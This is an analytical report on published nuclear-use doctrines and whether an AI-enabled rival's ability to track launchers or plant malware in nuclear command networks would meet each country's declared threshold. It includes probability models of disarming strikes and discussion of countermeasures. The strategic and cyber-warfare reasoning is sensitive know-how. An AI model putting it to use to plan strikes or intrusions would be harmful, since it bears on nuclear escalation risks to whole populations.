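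Two defence ministers have since cast doubt on how permanent the pledge is. In November 2016 Manohar Parrikar asked why India should bind itself to no first use, and his ministry said this was his personal opinion. Rajnath Singh spoke more deliberately in August 2019 at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site. He said that India had strictly adhered to the doctrine, but that "what happens in future depends on the circumstances". Neither remark changed the 2003 text. They are evidence that a future government might revise the doctrine, but weaker evidence that the present wording permits more than it appears to.

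The most specific suggestion of an unwritten exception comes from Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser from 2010 to 2014. In his book *Choices* (2016), he described a grey area in which India might find it useful to strike first, for instance if it were certain that a nuclear-armed adversary was about to launch. The political scientist Vipin Narang drew attention to the passage in 2017 and argued that India might be moving towards an option to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan could fire them. Menon's example is pre-emption against an imminent launch. He did not describe a further exception for striking a rival that was merely gaining an advantage.

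### Pakistan's four thresholds

An Indian ability to destroy Pakistan's arsenal would itself be a breakthrough from Pakistan's point of view. Pakistan has not published a list of conditions for nuclear use to compare it with. The nearest thing is a report by two Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini, who visited the country in January 2002. They spoke to Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal. As they recorded it, Pakistan's weapons were aimed solely at India, and Pakistan would use them only if its "very existence" as a state was at stake. Kidwai explained that this meant four situations, should deterrence fail:

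- India attacks Pakistan and conquers a large part of its territory.
- India destroys a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces.
- India strangles Pakistan economically.
- India pushes Pakistan into political destabilisation or creates large-scale internal subversion.

Kidwai ran the division for more than a decade, and few people were better placed to know. But the list is two visitors' summary of what he told them, and he was speaking during a military stand-off in which Pakistan had good reason to warn India. It is good evidence of official thinking in 2002, but much weaker evidence of a declared threshold than a Russian decree. It may also be out of date. Pakistan has since built short-range nuclear missiles for use against an invading army, and its officials now speak of "full spectrum deterrence", which they intend to deter smaller conventional attacks as well. Pakistan might therefore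 use nuclear weapons earlier in a war than the 2002 list suggests.

The second item, usually called the military threshold, requires India to have *destroyed* a large part of Pakistan's army or air force. The label could suggest that a shift in the military balance is enough. But a network that tracked every Pakistani launcher would not meet the threshold, however badly it weakened Pakistan's position, because it would destroy nothing.

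Kidwai used the four situations to define a threat to Pakistan's "very existence", and in each of them India has already done something to Pakistan. The phrase alone would leave more room for argument, since a state's existence can be at stake before anyone attacks it. Pakistan would then have a threat condition much like North Korea's. The fourth situation comes closest to covering a breakthrough because it does not require armed force. An Indian campaign of AI-generated propaganda and sabotage might meet it, but India would then be using its new capability rather than merely possessing it. The list does not cover a breakthrough by any other country.

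### North Korea's five cases

North Korea adopted its current nuclear law on 8 September 2022. The 2013 law it replaced provided for nuclear weapons to deter an invasion or attack by a nuclear state and to retaliate, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. The new law lists five cases in which North Korea can use nuclear weapons.

| Case | What the law requires | Kind of condition |
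|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, launched or judged to be near | Attack or warning |
| 2 | An attack of any kind on the leadership or the nuclear command, launched or judged to be near | Attack or warning |
| 3 | A fatal military attack on important strategic objects, launched or judged to be near | Attack or warning |
| 4 | An unavoidable need to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to take the initiative in it | Attack, since a war must be under way |
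| 5 | A catastrophic crisis for the state's existence and the people's safety that leaves only a nuclear response | Threat |

Each of the first three cases covers both an attack that an enemy has launched and one that Pyongyang judges to be near. The second condition separates North Korea from Russia. Watanabe (2024), in *North Korea’s Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption*, notes that both countries provide for nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on their nuclear command, but only North Korea provides for it before such an attack.

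The law sets no standard of evidence for judging that an attack is near, and North Korea has little means of gathering such evidence. APLN's *North Korea's Nuclear Use Doctrine* describes its ability to detect a small cruise missile operation as limited. Watanabe suspects that the drafters cared less about pre-empting an attack reliably than about frightening South Korea with the prospect of a war that begins with nuclear weapons, which would explain the loose wording. Even so, the law still requires an impending attack. A rival's new ability to attack fits these three cases only if they are read loosely, as was true of Arden's warning condition.

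The fourth case applies only in war. It could matter if an enemy made a breakthrough during a conflict over something else, because Kim might decide to "take the initiative" before the enemy could use its new system.

### The catastrophic crisis clause

Asia Business Daily's *Tensions on the Korean Peninsula Escalate to 'Gangdaegang' Level from Now On* translates the fifth case as a "catastrophic crisis" that endangers both the state's existence and its people's safety. The crisis must also create "an unavoidable situation where nuclear weapons must be used in response". Neither part mentions an attack. Translations of the clause vary a good deal. AKIpress' *North Korea declares being a nuclear state* refers to the existence of "other countries", but "other" should describe the cases, meaning those beyond the four already listed.

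That word supports a broad reading. The drafters had already dealt with attacks on the leadership, the nuclear command and strategic objects, so a clause for other cases ought to cover something different. The most obvious candidate is a conventional invasion, which could overrun the country without meeting any of the first three cases. On that view, the drafters were filling a gap in their list of attacks and were not considering a rival's capability breakthrough.

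Article 5, which comes just before the five cases, is a better argument for the narrow reading. It says the main principle is to use nuclear weapons as a last means against outside aggression and attack that seriously threaten the country. If the fifth case applies that principle, the crisis must come from an attack. But a "main" principle leaves room for exceptions, and the drafters referred to attacks in each of the first three cases but not in the fifth. On balance, the fifth case covers threats without requiring an attack, and its wording can cover a breakthrough that nobody has used.

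The clause covers only situations in which nothing but nuclear weapons will do, a real limit that summaries often leave out. Suppose South Korea follows the advice in 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) and builds an AI-driven "kill web" of satellites and drone swarms that automatically recognises North Korea's mobile launchers. While the system is being built, North Korea can disperse its launchers, build decoys or add submarines. It is already making its force more mobile, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). As long as those measures might work, nuclear use is not the only response left, and the clause applies only on a loose reading. The clause would apply once the system worked and nothing else could protect the force, but Kim would decide when that point had come.

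### The automatic strike

The five cases permit North Korea to use nuclear weapons, but a separate provision in Article 3 requires their use. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance.

North Korea's automatic-launch clause applies only if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. Smith's Reuters report described the clause as calling for automatic launches if the leadership or command systems "are threatened", which omits the attack and makes the threshold sound much lower than it is. The attack need not succeed, because endangering the system is enough, but a rival that acquired a decapitation option without using it would not meet the condition.

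Specialists disagree about what "automatically" means. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses compares the clause to Russia's Perimeter system, which can launch a command rocket that sends firing orders to surviving missiles. He thinks North Korea will probably try to build something similar in the long term, and he doubts that the clause gives officers advance authority to fire. In APLN's other commentary, Salma Shaheen of King's College London takes "automatically" and "immediately" to imply that officers do have this authority. She finds that hard to reconcile with Kim's behavior, since he has shown little sign of sharing control with anyone. The same event would trigger a launch under either arrangement.

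### Amendments through 2026

North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023 and revised the constitution again in March 2026, but it appears not to have changed the conditions for nuclear use in its 2022 law. South Korea released a copy of the revised text in May, and North Korea published it in full in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*).

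The new Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim. In the Institute for the Study of War's translation, he may also "delegate authority" over their use to the state's nuclear command body. The institute regards this as North Korea's first mention of delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that nothing has changed in practice, and reads the 2022 law as already providing for delegation. The dispute is about who may order nuclear use. Article 89 sets no conditions for that use, so it leaves the threshold unchanged.

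Several news reports in May nevertheless described a new doctrine of automatic retaliation if an enemy killed Kim. The Free Press Journal's *North Korea revises nuclear doctrine*, citing a briefing by South Korean intelligence, presented this as an update to Article 3 of the nuclear law, but the sentence it quoted is almost word for word the one from 2022. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* placed the mechanism in the constitution instead. Reporters most likely combined the new Article 89 with the old Article 3. In July, 38 North was still citing the 2022 law for North Korea's doctrine on pre-emptive and automatic use, and the law's five cases remain the text to test a breakthrough against.

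Israel cannot be tested in this way, because it has declared no threshold.

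## A rival able to destroy the nuclear force

The United States is already working on several parts of a system like Belmark's. Specialists disagree about how much AI could help make such a system able to destroy a nuclear force. Their dispute matters for the thresholds because the "use it or lose it" argument for firing early assumes that the rival's system would work.

### Finding and hitting the targets

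Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Pimpale describes two kinds of satellite that could search for them. Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud, and in some conditions it can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Neither would track submarines continuously, so Belmark would need underwater drones to follow each one after a satellite detected it. Today's drones struggle to operate on their own, but Pimpale expects AI to change that. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, and the same satellites could also search for trucks carrying missiles.

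Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours about a less expensive route, in which a state makes better use of data it already has. To find submarines, machine learning could combine sonar, satellite radar, intercepted signals and readings from magnetic detectors, which register how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field. On land, software could learn to recognise mobile launchers from photographs, which are easy to obtain because China parades its launchers through Beijing. The attacker would not need an exact position. In the unclassified studies Winter-Levy summarises, it narrows the search to an area and covers that area with nuclear warheads, so halving the area roughly halves the number of warheads it needs.

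Faster and more accurate missiles would help a rival destroy the rest of the force. Pimpale writes that a submarine could fire missiles on a low trajectory that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the victim very little time to launch on warning. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could also destroy a silo with a much smaller warhead. He estimates such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and fears leaders would find it easier to order.

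The attacker could keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to catch the survivors. The United States considered such a scheme, called Brilliant Pebbles, in the 1980s, but abandoned it because of the cost. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of the expense is skilled desk work. One of his examples is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers research and testing costs, which the maker must recover from a small number of sales.

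### Whether the threatened state can keep up

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon lists countermeasures that he expects would frustrate even a very advanced AI. The threatened state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Fearon thinks American missile defences helped lead Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop. He also passes on a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

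Winter-Levy and Lalwani list cheaper measures, none of which requires advanced AI. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The two are also sceptical about missile defence. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

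Pimpale replies that a state with a large AI lead might neutralise each new silo for less than its rival had paid to build it, and would therefore win a long competition. This is plausible for silos and submarines, which are expensive, but much less so for nets and dummies, which would remain cheap however AI changed the price of satellites. The attacker could try to train its software to detect real weapons despite them. The defender would then have strong reason to corrupt the training data, for instance by altering how its decoys behave whenever it expects to be watched. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Fearon cites this argument with approval, while Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

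The sceptics have the better case that an attacker could not be confident of destroying the entire nuclear force. Their case is weaker if AI progress is sudden, because most of the countermeasures they cite take time. Winter-Levy accepts that a state could become temporarily vulnerable if its rival improved faster than it could adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter, though the Navy could never have destroyed them all.

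He adds that a rival might not notice a breakthrough in analysing existing data but would almost certainly notice a fleet of drones or thousands of interceptors. A government cannot invoke a declared threshold over a breakthrough it does not know about, and a visible one would usually give it years to protect its force in other ways.

### How reliable the strike must be

Suppose Arden has 100 targets and Belmark has the same chance, *r*, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is *r*¹⁰⁰.

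| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

Even a weapon system that works 99 times in 100 would probably leave Arden with something to fire back.

Belmark could improve its odds by firing twice at each target. If each shot has a 95 percent chance of success, both will miss only once in 400 attempts, which raises the chance of destroying all 100 targets from 0.6 percent to 78 percent. This works if the misses come from faulty missiles, but not if Belmark has mistaken a dummy for a launcher, because both warheads will then land on the dummy.

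Missile defence also helps Belmark. If Belmark destroys 99 percent of the targets and its interceptors stop nine in ten of the missiles the survivors fire, the chance that nothing gets through is again about 90 percent. But that assumes each survivor fires one missile with one warhead. If the survivor is a submarine with 200 warheads, the same interceptors would let about 20 through.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, and dropping it does not always favour Arden. Suppose the 1 percent failure rate comes entirely from the risk of one software fault that would ruin the whole operation. Belmark would then have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100 targets and a 1 percent chance of destroying none. Its planners could not easily tell which case they were in. Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain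 and untested steps.

### When a disarming strike would pay

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for how much a state would have to gain from a first strike to make it worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the strike succeeds, *V* the value of success, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of striking in either case. If waiting is safe and has a value of zero, the state gains on average by striking only if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* is greater than zero. The threshold is therefore

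*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

Tan gives no figures for a nuclear war, so the values here are illustrative, with *D* at 100 and *I* at 1. With an even chance of success (*p* = 0.5), the prize must be worth 102, slightly more than the damage from retaliation. The required value falls to about 12 at *p* = 0.9 and about 2 at *p* = 0.99.

With 100 targets, this threshold falls steeply as Belmark's chance of destroying each one approaches certainty. At 95 percent, the prize would have to be worth about 17,000, and no political aim could plausibly justify the strike. At 99 percent the threshold is about 176, and at 99.9 percent about 12. Belmark's restraint could therefore weaken quickly near the end of its programme, after years in which better sensors had made little practical difference.

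The formula's most questionable assumption is that retaliation is all or nothing. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic specialists think roughly this way, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the few weapons that survived Belmark's strike could do damage of only 20, the threshold at 99 percent reliability would fall from 176 to about 37. A government that aims to limit damage could therefore be tempted by a much less reliable system, and its rival has reason to be afraid sooner.

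### "Use it or lose it"

The formula describes Belmark's temptation to strike. Arden's generals are more likely to tell their president that the force is about to become useless and that Arden should fire it first. Their argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Belmark can destroy nearly all of Arden's force.
2. Belmark will do so if Arden waits.
3. Arden will lose less by striking first.
4. Nothing else would protect Arden.

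Arden would find it very hard to establish that Belmark can disarm it, because even Belmark's planners could not be sure. Arden's intelligence service might see the satellites and drones and assume the system works, when its chance of complete success was 37 percent.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that Belmark *will* attack. Tan's formula assumes that waiting is safe, which is why a larger *D* makes a first strike less attractive. But his paper is mainly about a race to deploy very advanced AI, in which a disaster would hit the leader and the follower equally. The harm from disaster then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so it deters nobody. "Use it or lose it" makes a nuclear stand-off resemble that race, because if Arden will be devastated whatever it does, retaliation is no longer a reason to hold back.

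That reasoning is valid only if Arden is almost certain to be attacked. Suppose that either an attack or retaliation by Belmark would be a loss of 100 for Arden, that striking first adds a loss of 1, and that a first strike has a 5 percent chance of disarming Belmark. Arden's average loss from striking first is then 96, so striking is better than waiting only if the chance of a Belmark attack is above 96 percent. Counting subordination without war as a loss of 30 lowers that figure only to about 94 percent. No intelligence service could honestly claim that much confidence about a decision that Belmark's leaders may not have made.

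The main problem with the claim that striking first would reduce Arden's losses is that the 5 percent is probably generous. Arden has no tracking network of its own, so Belmark's submarines would survive and could retaliate in full. Striking before Belmark completes its network would not change this, because Belmark's ability to retaliate does not depend on that network.

Arden could instead use non-nuclear force against the network. Lalwani mentions that a state could use anti-satellite weapons to open gaps in a rival's coverage and move its launchers through them, though she thinks this is more likely in a conflict than in peacetime because it is so provocative.

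A more careful general might recommend firing one or two weapons to frighten Belmark into stopping. Fearon compares confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and limited nuclear use is one way to raise the bid. This is almost the opposite of "use it or lose it", because a limited strike depends on keeping most of the force in reserve as a threat rather than firing it all. If Belmark's system worked, a limited strike would also give Belmark a strong reason to use it.

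The last claim, that nothing else would protect Arden, is usually false. If Arden dispersed its force from 100 targets to 200, Belmark's chance of destroying them all would fall from 37 to 13 percent, assuming 99 percent reliability per target. Goldstein and Salib mention a much more desperate measure, in which a weak state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile in place and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences could not stop that, because no missiles would be needed. They call such strategies extraordinarily dangerous, but even these would leave Arden with no reason to fire first.

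Arden could also adopt launch on warning. It would then lose its silo-based missiles only if it failed to fire them after Belmark's attack had begun, so it would not have to decide whether to launch while Belmark was still at peace. But a false alarm could lead Arden to launch by mistake. If the chance of that were 1 percent each year, the risk over ten years would be nearly 10 percent. That is a terrible risk, though a deliberate first strike would make nuclear war certain. In Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball urges the nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation, partly because AI will leave commanders less time to think and make them more likely to trust a machine's analysis over their own. Dispersal is therefore the better choice where there is time for it.

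Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a state which expected to lose its deterrent might feel overwhelming pressure to strike on incomplete information. That is too little time to build a submarine, but a government can send more of its existing submarines to sea, scatter its trucks and put up nets at short notice. Fearon considers a deliberate first strike unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about the two sides' fear of each other in a severe crisis.

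### A protest from Moscow and Beijing

Russia and China have publicly objected to almost exactly the combination of weapons that would make up a disarming option. In the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), signed in Moscow on 8 May, the two governments complained of weapons near their borders that could "perform decapitating and disarming strikes". They described how an attacker might strike first and then use missile defences to "repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They called Golden Dome, President Trump's newly announced missile defence programme, "deeply destabilizing", and objected that it would also encourage work on destroying missiles before launch. In *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, Liang (2025) interprets this as accusing Washington of deliberately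 acquiring a first-strike capability.

Neither government said that such a capability would be a ground for nuclear use, though this would have been a natural place to say so. They called for talks on a treaty against weapons in space, promised closer coordination, and repeated the five nuclear powers' January 2022 declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their strongest promise was to "counter" policies aimed at military superiority, and they did not mention using nuclear weapons to do it. They mentioned AI once, as a subject for further cooperation.

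The two governments also rejected the terms a state would need to justify firing early. In their joint statement, they put "preventive" and "preemptive" in quotation marks and wrote that such an attack is "in fact a first strike". The statement was about American plans and does not bind either country's nuclear forces. Even so, a Russian or Chinese leader who later claimed a right to preventive use would have to explain why the same objection did not apply.

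Russia and China have continued to protest against Golden Dome without declaring it a nuclear threshold. The Star's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (2026) reports that the two presidents condemned it again in Beijing on 20 May 2026 as a threat to global strategic stability. Both documents are balance-of-power statements, in the terms used for Russia's doctrine.

### Four situations under the published doctrines

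Whether a rival's new capability meets a published threshold depends on what the rival does with it. In each of the following cases, the rival can destroy the nuclear force of the state that declared the threshold.

- *Capability alone.* Relations are normal and the rival's forces are on ordinary duty.
- *Crisis.* The two states are in a serious dispute over something else, but there is no sign that the rival is preparing to strike.
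- *Strike preparations.* The rival's missile crews are on full alert and are receiving the positions of the state's launchers and submarines.
- *Ultimatum.* The rival demands political concessions and threatens to destroy the nuclear force if it does not get them.

| Doctrine | Capability alone | Crisis | Strike preparations | Ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
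| China | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| India | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| France | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits only if stretched | Fits only if stretched |
| Britain | Fits only if stretched | Fits only if stretched | Fits, if self-defence covers imminent attack | Fits only if stretched |
| United States | Fits only if stretched | Fits only if stretched | Fits | Fits |
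| North Korea | Fits, if nothing else can protect the force | Fits, if nothing else can protect the force | Fits | Fits, if yielding would end the state |

If a rival merely has the ability to destroy a country's nuclear force, North Korea's "catastrophic crisis" clause is the only declared threshold that can cover the case without a strained reading, and only if Kim has no other way left to protect his force.

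A crisis makes a disarming strike more likely, but under most of the doctrines it doesn't change whether the threshold is met, because they require an act against the state and a dispute is not one. An American president could more easily describe the circumstances as "extreme", but the danger to vital interests would still come from a capability the rival had not used. If the crisis became a conventional war, the fighting might meet several other conditions, including Russia's clause on aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty, whether or not the rival could carry out a disarming strike.

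Visible preparations for a strike matter most in deciding whether a declared threshold has been met. An American president who used nuclear weapons to prevent a disarming attack would be defending vital interests in the ordinary sense of the term. The British formula covers the same decision if self-defence includes acting against an imminent attack. A French president would have to treat preparations for an attack as aggression already under way. North Korea's law permits nuclear use when an attack is judged to be near.

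Russia, China and India would still have to wait until the rival had fired. A leader who strictly followed the Russian or Chinese text would have to launch while the enemy's missiles were in the air or rely on enough of the force surviving. This helps explain both countries' complaints about disarming strikes.

The four situations Kidwai described for Pakistan in 2002 do not cover the first three cases. An Indian ultimatum might count as "political destabilisation" if it caused turmoil in Pakistan, but the demand alone would not.

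### The ultimatum

A state that could disarm its rivals might never need to do so. Goldstein and Salib imagine it dictating terms to the rest of the world, demanding tribute under threat of annihilation, or annexing large areas. A disarming option comes closest to meeting a threat condition in this case, because the rival has announced its hostile purpose and other states no longer have to infer it from a network of satellites.

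The announcement meets the American formula, since the United States now has a definite threat to defend its vital interests against. Russia's conditions require actual aggression, and an ultimatum only threatens it, so a rival could demand that Moscow give up a province without meeting any of those conditions. The British case depends on the deadline. A threat to strike within the hour is close to an imminent attack, but a demand that expires in six months leaves time for other responses. A French president would again have to treat the threat of aggression as aggression.

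Whether North Korea's "catastrophic crisis" clause applied would depend partly on how much the rival demanded. If the rival demanded an end to missile tests, Kim could comply and the state would survive, so the clause would not apply. If it demanded that he give up power, he could hardly regard compliance as a way to escape the crisis.

Fearon doubts that such demands would get far against a nuclear power. A state can respond to coercion on a vital matter by raising the risk of nuclear war, and he notes that Kim has not given up his nuclear programme despite the enormous American lead over North Korea in wealth and weapons. A state would lose this option if its rival could disarm it with certainty, but would keep it if the rival had a 90 percent chance of success, because the rival would still face a one in ten chance of retaliation if it carried out its threat.

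Belmark would also weaken its position by making the threat. Its chance of destroying every target is highest when Arden suspects nothing and keeps its launchers in their usual places. Once Belmark has named a deadline, Arden can scatter its trucks, send every available submarine to sea and put its missile crews on alert to launch on warning. Even if Belmark had a 99 percent chance of destroying each target when it sent the ultimatum, it could not count on the same chance when the deadline arrived.

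## A rival able to disable leadership and command

Belmark can build its satellites and underwater drones without touching anything that belongs to Arden, but it may have to enter Arden's nuclear command network just to acquire the ability to disable it by cyberattack. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that attackers must generally tailor malware to its target, which takes detailed intelligence about the network, and that they often plant the code in peacetime and leave it inactive until a crisis (Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*). General hacking skill therefore becomes a decapitation option against Arden only after Belmark has done some work inside Arden's systems.

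This makes the case harder than the disarming option, because there may be no point at which Belmark can disable Arden's leadership and command but has done nothing to Arden. Arden is also unlikely to learn of this ability from an ultimatum. Malware stops working once the victim finds it and closes the hole that let it in, so Belmark would lose much of its advantage by revealing it.

### Four steps into a command network

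Belmark's preparations might go through four steps, all in peacetime.

- *Skill.* Belmark trains an AI system that can break into well-defended networks, but does not direct it at Arden.
- *Mapping from outside.* Belmark photographs Arden's antennas, intercepts its radio traffic and identifies the firms that supply its equipment. It enters no system.
- *Dormant code.* Belmark plants software in Arden's command network and leaves it inactive.
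- *Brief disablement.* Belmark shuts down one communications relay for ten minutes.

The table treats Russia, the United States and North Korea in turn as the victim. It tests only their declared thresholds concerning command systems and leadership.

| Step | Russia's condition 19(c) | American list of 2018 | North Korea's case on leadership and command | North Korea's automatic strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
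| Skill | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits only if stretched | Does not fit |
| Mapping from outside | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits only if stretched | Does not fit |
| Dormant code | Fits on the literal reading, if the facility is essential | Fits only if stretched | Fits, if Kim judges an attack to be near | Fits only if stretched |
| Brief disablement | Fits on the literal reading, if the facility is essential | Fits, if the attack is "significant" | Fits | Fits, if the outage endangers the system |

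Under Russia's declared threshold, the answer changes when the rival plants the code. Acquiring the skill and mapping the facilities don't alter them, but installing software is an action against a facility, and 19(c) covers "actions" affecting critical infrastructure. The informal translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute uses "a strike" instead, which would put the change later because few people would call inactive code a strike. An American planner who relied on that translation might approve an intrusion, believing it was well below Russia's threshold.

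In the Russian Foreign Ministry's English translation, condition 19(c) covers only facilities whose disablement "would disrupt" the nuclear response. The Russian noun, *sryv*, is stronger and suggests a breakdown of the response. If Moscow could send its orders by several other routes, losing one relay would not cause such a breakdown, and neither the code nor the ten-minute outage would clearly meet the condition.

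The American list covers only "attacks" on such systems. Acton distinguishes cyber espionage, which collects data without otherwise damaging the system, from a cyberattack, which undermines the system's operation, usually by corrupting data or making it unavailable. By that definition, dormant code is not yet an attack, so it cannot meet the American threshold until something stops working. The attack must also be "significant", a term that the 2018 review does not explicitly define, as the Arms Control Association points out. Air & Space Forces Magazine took the review to cover a "debilitating" cyberattack, and a ten-minute outage would hardly count as one. A president could argue that the list includes attacks on command and control without setting any minimum. That argument would be weaker under the 2022 text, which gives no examples and refers to attacks with strategic effect.

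North Korea's law is the most permissive of the three about evidence, because one of its five cases covers an attack on the leadership or nuclear command that Pyongyang judges to be near. Skill and mapping show only that a rival could attack, but code hidden in Kim's command network already has a chosen target and could be activated at once. Kim could judge an attack to be near on that evidence and stay within the law's wording, though he might be wrong, because the code might only copy messages. The automatic-launch clause applies only when an attack endangers the command system, so it is first met at the outage. This result is more alarming than the others in the table because the clause requires a nuclear strike rather than merely permitting one.

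### Telling spying from preparation

Arden's technicians might find the dormant code during a crisis. Acton writes that working out whether malware is for spying, attack or both can take longer than leaders have. Even proof that the code only copies data would not rule out an attack, because Belmark could send destructive code through the same security hole until Arden closes it.

Code that only spies can also help an attacker. If it reveals where Arden's mobile launchers are, Belmark can target them. If Arden finds the code in its network, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed, and may fear that an attack is close. Arden rarely gets such evidence about satellite surveillance, because a state that hides launchers under netting generally doesn't know whether the netting has worked unless someone attacks them.

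The technicians may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke later said that officials had "assumed" Baghdad was responsible. The culprits were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter American nuclear networks today, so malware planted by one of them could be discovered during a confrontation with another. A government might then correctly conclude that its threshold had been met but hold the wrong state responsible.

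*Entanglement*, the reliance of nuclear and conventional forces on the same systems, creates a similar problem in wartime. Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) warns that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten shared systems in space or far from the likely battlefield. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes on shared systems that are meant only to weaken an enemy's conventional operations. For example, if the United States fielded long-range non-nuclear gliders, Russia would probably need its early-warning satellites to detect them. American commanders would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war, even though the satellites also warn Russia of nuclear missiles.

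Malware can also cause an incidental attack by spreading from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these systems could connect the two networks.

The American list in the 2018 review does not exempt incidental attacks. An enemy that disabled an American warning satellite used for both nuclear and conventional operations would have attacked a listed system, even if its aim was to win a conventional battle. Acton considers the review's nuclear threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries may dismiss it as bluster.

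### Believing in an attack that has not happened

A breakthrough can lead a government to believe that an attack condition has been met even when its rival has only acquired the capability. Acton argues that a state that doubts it could detect a cyberattack may rationally conclude, without any sign of one, that it might be under attack. Operators may also attribute an ordinary fault to sabotage, especially if they would otherwise be blamed for it. A false belief in hidden malware can remain dangerous indefinitely, whereas the danger from a false missile warning ends within an hour, when no missiles arrive.

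Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose Arden's president begins each week thinking there is a 1 percent chance that a missile attack is under way. Arden's satellites detect 99 percent of real attacks and give a false alarm in 0.1 percent of quiet weeks. An alarm raises the president's estimate to about 91 percent, and a week without one lowers it to about 0.01 percent.

Now suppose the president gives a cyberattack the same 1 percent chance. Half of attacks cause a visible fault, but old equipment also causes faults in 40 percent of weeks without an attack. A fault raises the estimate only to 1.2 percent, and a week without one lowers it only to 0.8 percent. The president's estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. If news of Belmark's AI raises that assumption to 30 percent, the president will still put the chance of an attack at 26 percent after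 a week without a fault.

Russia's policy offers little protection against this mistake. It requires "reliable data" for both of its conditions on missile and air attack, but not for 19(c), where such data would be hardest to get. A Russian president who wrongly believed that malware had entered the command system could sincerely claim that 19(c) had been met. The claim would be false, because nobody had acted on a Russian facility, but it would be hard to disprove in time.

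Research on cyber operations is more reassuring. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, reports that studies of real operations, war games and survey experiments have not linked cyber operations to more violent crises. So far, people have also been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by cyber vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that leaders do not usually answer hacking with force, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a serious intrusion into nuclear command, which would threaten far more than most of the operations researchers have been able to study.

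Schneider worries most about attacks that corrupt data, because operators who catch one false reading may stop trusting the whole system. One precedent is the Stuxnet virus, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, which destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings.

### Whether AI could disable nuclear command

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command. AI might help an attacker enter a rival's networks, disable its early-warning systems and disrupt the transmission of orders. He also called this the most uncertain part of the subject, because nobody knows whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

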